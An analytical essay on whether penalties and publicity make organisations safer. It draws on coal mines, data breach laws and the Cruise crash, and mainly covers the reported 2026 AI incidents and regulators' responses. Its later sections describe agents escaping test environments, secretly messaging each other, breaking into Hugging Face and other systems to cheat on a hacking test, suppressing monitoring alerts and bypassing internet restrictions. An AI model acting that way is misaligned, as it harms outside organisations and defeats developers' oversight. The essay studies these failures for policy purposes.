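Companies can also become safer after an accident without any penalty. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and found that mines learned both from their own disasters and from those of others. The study covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to Madsen's university, BYU.

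| Event | Effect on the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then fades; gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another mine | About 2.5% to 3% lower | Grows after three or four years, then fades |

A mine becomes much safer after its own disaster, and the improvement begins well before most legal cases would end. But within about five years the mine is as dangerous as before. Madsen suggests staff turnover as a reason, because 37% of mining employees leave each year. At that rate, only about 40% of those present at the accident remain after two years, and about 10% after five. He could not test this explanation directly.

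Mines learned far less from accidents elsewhere than from their own. This weakens the hope that one AI developer's disaster will teach all the others, although the small effects may add up in coal mining, where there were about 39 fatal accidents a year. The effect on other mines later grew, probably because of stricter regulation, according to BYU. If so, other mines improved mainly because the government changed its requirements.

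A fine against one paper mill improved neighbouring mills almost as much as the mill itself, while a death at one mine did little to improve other mines. One possible reason is that managers can blame an accident elsewhere on conditions they don't share, but can't as easily dismiss a fine from their own regulator. This is only a guess, because the studies measure different things.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) reports a similar cycle in the pharmaceutical industry. After a serious error, a company pays more attention to safety. As time passes without another, its attention drifts back towards other goals such as innovation, and the conditions for a new error return. This can happen without anyone deciding to be careless, because managers have limited time and safety work looks less urgent when nothing has gone wrong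 for a while.

A regime that relies on rare events would have to work against this cycle. Suppose that a developer has a 10% yearly chance of a serious incident, and that its extra care after an incident fades as fast as a coal mine's. It would have an incident every ten years on average. Over those ten years, it would be most careful for the first two, become gradually less careful over the next three, and be no more careful than before the incident for the last five. If the extra care prevented further incidents, they would be further apart and the developer would have more time to forget.

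A fine that arrived two or three years after an incident, as attention was fading, might help by reminding the company why it had changed its practices. None of these studies tested this, and the reminder would only work if the developer had made changes in the first place. AI developers may also forget faster than mining companies, because they replace their models and test environments every few months.

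Like supporters of blameless reporting in aviation, Madsen thinks investigators should concentrate more on finding out exactly what happened and less on punishing those who seem to be at fault. He also wants mine operators to learn more from minor accidents, since these are common and kill fewer people.

### Telling the people who could be hurt

Data breach laws are one of the closest precedents for a duty to report AI incidents. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and most other states followed within a few years. These laws require a company that loses certain personal data to notify the people affected, but they do not usually punish the company for the breach itself.

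States' data breach disclosure laws took effect on different dates, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states with and without a law in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The effect is modest, and customers may have contributed to it as much as companies. A company that must disclose a breach has a reason to protect its data better, but a customer who receives a notice can also cancel a credit card before a thief uses it. We can't tell from the overall fall in identity theft how much each contributed. The figures also come from victims' complaints, and the notices may have made people more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit.

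The comparison with breach notices is not very encouraging for the AI laws, because a breach notice goes to somebody who can act on it the same day, while an American AI incident report goes confidentially to a state agency. If Hugging Face had not itself detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents, a report to an emergency office would have helped the company only if officials had passed on the warning.

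### Why the AI industry is harder to regulate this way

OSHA's rules apply to about 8 million workplaces, and Madsen had more than 20,000 mines to study. In such large groups, even rare accidents happen often enough for managers to hear of them and for researchers to measure whether a policy works. There are only a few frontier developers, so a couple of quiet years or a single bad one would be weak evidence of whether a law is working. Suppose a new law cuts the 10% yearly risk at each of five developers by two-thirds, roughly as much as a fine did among the mills. There would still be about a one-in-two chance of a serious incident within four years. If one happened, critics would probably call the law a failure even though it had greatly reduced the risk.

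Older industries also have frequent small violations. In an average month, more than 2% of the mills exceeded their limits, so regulators had many chances to act before a river was badly damaged. AI developers make small mistakes too, but the American incident definitions cover almost none of them. A regulator that may act only after a serious failure cannot build a reputation for enforcement by acting on minor violations.

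Someone also has to look for violations. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year, and OSHA has roughly 2,000 inspectors. AI regulators have much less capacity. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They add that most state legislatures lack their own technical advisers.

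Finally, the older industries have long and consistent records. The mills' monthly reports let Shimshack and Ward see whether mills complied even when no inspector had visited. By contrast, public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on the news media. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rise in these reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

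They found one exception in self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and miles driven, so anyone can calculate an accident rate. The state also decides which companies may operate there. This makes self-driving cars the part of the AI industry most like the older hazardous industries. A crash in 2023 tested this kind of oversight.

### The Cruise crash

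Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. They played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. The company's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other things.

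| Date | Time since the crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | 1 day | Cruise shows officials the video and files a report that omits the dragging |
| 24 October 2023 | 22 days | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | 24 days | Cruise stops driverless operations across the United States |
| November 2023 | 5 to 7 weeks | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software; its chief executive resigns |
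| December 2023 | About 10 weeks | Cruise dismisses nine senior staff and cuts about a quarter of its workforce |
| June 2024 | 8 months | California's utilities regulator imposes a penalty of $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | 12 months | The federal road safety regulator announces a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| 14 November 2024 | 13 months | Cruise admits to filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |

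The suspension changed Cruise's conduct. Until then, its cars had continued to carry passengers using the same software as the car that dragged the woman. Two days after the suspension, the company stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to. It changed the software within weeks. Cruise was also under pressure from a federal investigation and national news coverage, but it had faced both for days without stopping.

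Cruise had already replaced its leaders and recalled its cars before the federal penalties came. The settlements added some duties, such as more detailed reporting and a plan for better compliance. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which General Motors was spending billions of dollars. In December 2024, less than a month after the last fine, General Motors decided to stop funding robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition.

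The case also shows how much a company can lose by hiding facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both misrepresentation and danger to the public when it suspended Cruise. If Cruise had given a full account on 3 October, it might have faced a shorter suspension, or only a recall. The fines for the false reports were about as large as the maximum under the American AI laws, but the suspension cost Cruise far more.

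California could act within three weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The new laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require frontier developers to get such permission. In its current case against OpenAI, California has had to ask a court to order the company to stop dangerous tests.

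## How quickly did AI developers change after the incidents of 2026, and why?

California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash. As far as the public record shows, no authority ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Both companies still halted some of their work within days of discovering the break-ins. News outlets had reported no fine against either company by early December, so a penalty can't have caused these early changes, although fear of one may have contributed.

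### The break-ins

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to message one another on a shared internal server and to reach the internet through it. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with a security problem on the server in early July did not grasp what it meant. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the server and let testing resume. By 8 July, the agents were online again and had a new message board.

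The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, but this did not improve their scores. A few agents judged the break-in to be outside their task and refused to join in.

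Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. The two sides in the later court case disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that staff made the connection the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came eight days after the break-in began.

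Anthropic then checked its own tests for the same kind of failure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs, which found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. These models had not needed to escape, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left internet access open. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

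Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, these break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer.

### What the companies changed

The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 21 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI announces that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | 2 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
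| 30 July | 9 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| 7 August | 17 | OpenAI slows the release of its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 28 August | 38 | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 31 August | 41 | Anthropic says that its cybersecurity evaluations and most of its paused training have resumed |
| 16 September | 57 | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting misalignment (models acting against their developer's aims) |
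| 20 September | 61 | An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training, and a wider pause follows |
| 28 September | 69 | News outlets report that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI made its first changes before its announcement, and began stopping the test runs on 19 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and let each kind of work resume only after a separate check. The pause that made headlines in August was narrower, covering only reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. That pause seems to have ended by the time OpenAI announced it, though the largest planned run stayed on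 hold for longer.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of advanced models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work.

OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July, but it wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, because it tuned its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, much of the fix was to apply a precaution that the company had already developed but wasn't using on those tests.

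Anthropic made similar changes, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It added software that blocks a model's escape attempts before they take effect, and moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a list of practices, including confirming before every test that the environment is offline.

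The company also changed its explanation. On 30 July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. A month later it said that operational problems were not the only cause and that the models had two faults: they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The first explanation would have supported a quick repair of the test environment, but the second also requires changes to training, which take longer.

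Almost all the evidence of these changes comes from the companies themselves, which wrote it while officials, customers and investors were watching. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and other news reports relay Anthropic's post without checking it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents independently, but they studied why the agents behaved as they did, so their work can't confirm that every new control is in place.

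### What the authorities did, and when

| Date | Days since 21 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 August | 14 | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 24 August | 34 | Alabama announces a subpoena; the EU's AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 30 September | 71 | California subpoenas OpenAI; an official confirms a federal inquiry into the industry |
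| 6 November | 108 | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI |
| December or January | 133 or more | The European Commission may open formal proceedings |

American states acted first. A group of attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They may still have been working out the basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which the company says it never intended to do. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

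California's subpoena came on 30 September, which probably explains why the Los Angeles Times places it in September and IBTimes UK in October. On the same day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, although the FTC may well examine the break-in now.

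Sources disagree about when the EU's AI Office first acted. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand.

Those first requests covered general duties, such as security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. A separate set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. In an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

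Sources disagree on when the AI Office first asked about the break-ins themselves. Euronews reported on 14 October that the requests already covered them and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dated the questions to October. But Virkkunen described the earlier requests as general. She said the specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which affected Europe, went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). There may have been an earlier, unannounced round, but 6 November is the only date an official has publicly given for the specific questions.

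According to Mondaq, if a developer responds inadequately to a request for information, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer has more reason to fear that restriction than a fine it could pay out of a few weeks' revenue.

The Commission may first have to show that the AI Act applies. Some legal experts say that it covers models on the market, not models still being tested. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources say that officials might also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic could contest either argument in court, which would delay any sanctions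 further.

By early December the Commission had still "only sent requests for information", according to its spokesperson. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Those proceedings would only begin the process of deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

### California's case against OpenAI

California was the first state to sue over the break-in, 128 days after it began and 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had restarted its large training run 80 days before the suit and had already declared Astra safe enough to release. The suit came too late to influence either decision, though the threat of one could have.

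One of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it was breaking its internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that the company let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.

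The other claim is public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community rather than one victim. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing. Nuisance law suits this case because the state can ask a judge to stop a continuing danger before anyone is injured, whereas the incident definition in California's own AI law mostly requires an injury.

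Besides citing the Hugging Face break-in, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents got into code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data. He also cites the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control. He alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender profits, and pay civil penalties for each violation. It also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works. These orders matter most for safety because a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly regardless of the fine, and could in principle do so before the case ends.

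OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also says it will keep working with the attorney general's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

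OpenAI itself admitted in August that its staff had seen agents in late May using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report as an account of missed warnings. The admission supports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

### Why did they change before anyone had punished them?

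Fear of a penalty is hard to rule out, because OpenAI had good reason to fear one when it discovered the break-in. The AI Office was about to gain the power to fine it. Bonta had also signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, which required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. If this is the committee in the agreement, as seems likely, a legal commitment was already affecting who heard about the incident.

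Developers had also just seen the federal government act quickly. In June the Trump administration cracked down on Anthropic's models to try to prevent a hacking crisis, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Before OpenAI's delay of Astra became public, the company told the White House about it, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have wanted to avoid similar treatment.

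However, OpenAI took its most abrupt step, stopping the tests and much of its research work, before the states sent their first letter. It also published its account of the missed warnings two days after Alabama announced a subpoena, when a company concerned mainly with liability would probably have admitted less. But openness can also be a legal strategy, and METR and Redwood published their own findings on the same day, so the story would have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing.

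The best evidence that publicity influenced developers comes from a different incident. OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts, and the company did not disclose this. Outside researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The framework followed eleven days later. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks earlier and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If that is right, OpenAI promised a framework only after the incident became public, although its leaders had known about it for weeks.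 OpenAI may already have been drafting the framework, but publicity seems at least to have brought the announcement forward.

There is less evidence that customers forced the changes. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had not affected customer data or its products, and its revenue grew strongly that quarter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes some customers' annoyance when Anthropic suspended its latest models. The head of one security company said access to the most advanced one did not necessarily need restricting yet. A developer that listened only to customers like him would have ended its pauses sooner.

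Planned share offerings could push a developer either way, because a company about to sell shares wants to look responsible but also wants new models and growing sales. In mid-August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause just after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Because both companies were planning to list, the listings can't explain why they differed. Their conduct differed less than their statements, though. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped some of its own higher-risk training for several weeks.

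Staff pressure is a plausible reason for the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Axios does not give their reasons, and Freedman is an outsider making a guess. But his guess fits the effect of OSHA's press releases on factories, where managers seemed to worry more about their workers' reaction than about the regulator. AI researchers can also judge for themselves whether a safeguard works, so a company would find it hard to satisfy them with a public announcement.

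The developers' own need for working safeguards probably explains the emergency halts best. OpenAI was itself a victim, as its agents had caused an outage on 4 July and by 19 July some had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Any company would stop that, whatever the law said. Altman, its chief executive, has also said that the unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's second reason for slowing down is evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so some of the delay might have happened even without the attack.

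Anthropic's actions in the spring also suggest that engineers can fix a danger they recognise without any threat from a regulator, but may need an incident to recognise it. In April, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. No fine or scandal had forced it to do so. But this effort missed the tests that outside companies ran, where the first break-ins were happening that same month.

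OpenAI's early handling of its problem shows that engineering concern has a limited effect on behaviour. In early July, when the failure was internal and nobody outside knew, the company rebuilt a server and resumed testing within days. Two weeks later, when there was an outside victim and a public announcement, it stopped research across the company. Publicity may explain the stronger response, but OpenAI also knew much more by then and the damage was far worse, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

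Dates alone can't separate these explanations, because within about four weeks OpenAI faced a public victim, a letter from fifteen states, a new European enforcer, departing staff, a coming share sale and a new model that alarmed its own testers. A company may also change partly because it fears a subpoena, even before one is issued. Internal emails and minutes would be better evidence, and some may eventually reach court because the states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

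Engineers probably stopped the tests because the tests were out of control. Publicity probably made OpenAI disclose more, and sooner. The threat of legal action may have influenced how long the pauses lasted and how thoroughly the companies documented their repairs, but no public evidence shows how much.

### Did the changes last?

Most of the pauses ended within six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Anthropic had resumed external cybersecurity testing by 31 August, Reuters reported, but some high-risk training environments remained closed pending review.

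Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a pause should be judged by whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not by how many weeks it lasts. Freedman said that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

OpenAI has some evidence of progress. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added bait that a model could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, attacked the bait in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test closely resembles the last accident, so it is a poor guide to failures of a different kind. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

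The next failure came on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it was pausing all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites, so the 20 September failure may not have been the only reason.

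The response was broader than the one in August. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer that only wanted to look careful would probably not give up a release. But the decision also shows that the summer's fixes had not produced a way to train models that reliably stay within their limits.

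In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites both the report and the research in his complaint. Monitoring was the most important part of OpenAI's response to the July break-in, so a model that can disable it threatens that response.

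Some of the more than 80 losses of control happened before the July break-in and came to light only because people started looking. One example is the entry into Australian government websites in June. So the number of reported incidents could rise for months even while the companies were getting safer. The September escape is stronger evidence that failures recurred, because it certainly happened after the new controls came in.

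### Did one developer's incident change the others?

General deterrence would mean that Google, Meta and xAI became more careful because of what happened to OpenAI. Since nobody had penalised OpenAI, the other three companies could have reacted only to its embarrassment, its repair costs and the investigations.

Anthropic's response is the clearest example of one developer reacting to another's failure. It began searching two days after OpenAI's announcement, which it gives as the reason, but stopped testing only when it found signs that its own models had done something similar. Coal mines, by contrast, improved only slightly after a fatal accident at another mine. AI developers run very similar tests on similar models, so it may be harder for them to believe that a rival's accident couldn't happen to them. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's failure only because OpenAI explained what had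 gone wrong. A confidential report to a state office would not have had the same effect.

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers may spread the lesson to other developers, since the testers can use the same practices when they work for those developers.

There is little evidence about the other three companies. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told a meeting of the EU's scientific advisers on 9 October that Google DeepMind and Meta had also lost control of agents. The companies may have found some of these cases by following Anthropic's example and checking their records, but nobody has shown this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did not think the whole industry needed to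 slow down. Meta may have been responding to its rivals' trouble, to its own incidents or to problems specific to Muse.

Neither Google nor xAI appears to have announced a pause comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Axios reports that all the frontier companies signed a public letter on "pacing" the development of AI. The letter did not commit them to any particular test, safeguard or delay. Anthropic said at the end of August that the industry still needed a way to verify that everyone was slowing down.

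## Are serious failures rare, or rarely reported?

There is no public record of an escaped AI agent injuring anyone, but developers lose control of their agents much more often than a list of legally reportable incidents would suggest. California may not have received any reports required by its law in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of worrying behaviour.

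### From none to tens of thousands

Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force in 2026, and no official has publicly confirmed an incident that met its definition. Such incidents may have occurred without public confirmation, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but acknowledged more than 80 to the attorney general's office, so the public had heard about at most a third of them (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). Outside researchers had also found fewer than 80, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

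It isn't clear what the 80 cases were. In a press release, the California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face break-in "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the figure in the complaint is for losses of control, only some of which are described as attacks on outsiders. The Attorney General also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so the state may not know exactly what the figure includes.

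*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, gives the largest count. *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (Anews, 2026) relays the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around safeguards, escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the cases had caused no known harm. Some came from red-teaming, where staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The anonymous sources expected the total to grow.

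A number this large is less surprising given how many tests developers run. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* notes that they can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces thousands of cases. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. By contrast, Anthropic's search of 141,006 past runs after the Hugging Face attack found three real break-ins, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The models and tests were different, but a count of attempts can be hundreds of times larger than a count of break-ins.

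The number of incidents also depends on what is counted as one. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or 700, and nobody has published the counting rule behind the "tens of thousands" figure.

| What is counted | Number | Why it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that met California's legal definition | None publicly confirmed | Usually requires death or injury; reports are confidential |
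| Losses of control that OpenAI had made public | 27 | The company chose what to disclose |
| Losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to California | More than 80 | Includes cases the public had not heard about |
| Cases under review at OpenAI, Anthropic and among outside researchers | Tens of thousands | Includes failed attempts and deliberate provocation |

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards drawn from the news. The database recorded about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024. It covers every kind of AI, and it includes a test that goes wrong inside a company only if a journalist hears of it.

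Grave harm has been rare, but the failures that might one day lead to it are common, so the rarity of penalties is partly a choice by legislators. If California could have imposed a small penalty for one in ten of OpenAI's 80 cases, OpenAI alone would have received eight, whereas the five careless developers in the earlier example together received one every four years.

### How the definitions applied to Hugging Face

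OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe incident the company had seen, but it probably did not have to be reported in California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines the definition of a reportable incident that the three state laws share. Three of its four categories require harm that did not occur here, so only the category for deceptive models could apply.

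An incident must meet several conditions to fall into that category. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable, because the agents cheated on a test that OpenAI had set them but may have used every means available without trying to hide it. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, which is probably true here, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the deception must show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and the connection to a future disaster is indirect.

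They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, but state officials later came to the same conclusion, that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered a model that did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face agents fit the first condition well, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the agents demonstrably increased that risk.

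Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer must settle difficult questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report an event. Often nobody can answer those questions without the information that the report is supposed to provide. They would prefer a reporting duty based on how much an event is likely to teach the government about the risks, which would include events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures.

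### What reached the authorities, and when

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office but not every later case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | What authorities were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | The EU received reports from Anthropic; dates not public |
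| RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal report to the EU by mid-September |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Australia's prime minister, about 24 September | OpenAI told the agency concerned after 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI reported it to the EU; below California's threshold |
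| German-language wiki | August or earlier | Outside researchers, 4 September | No report to the EU |

Independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

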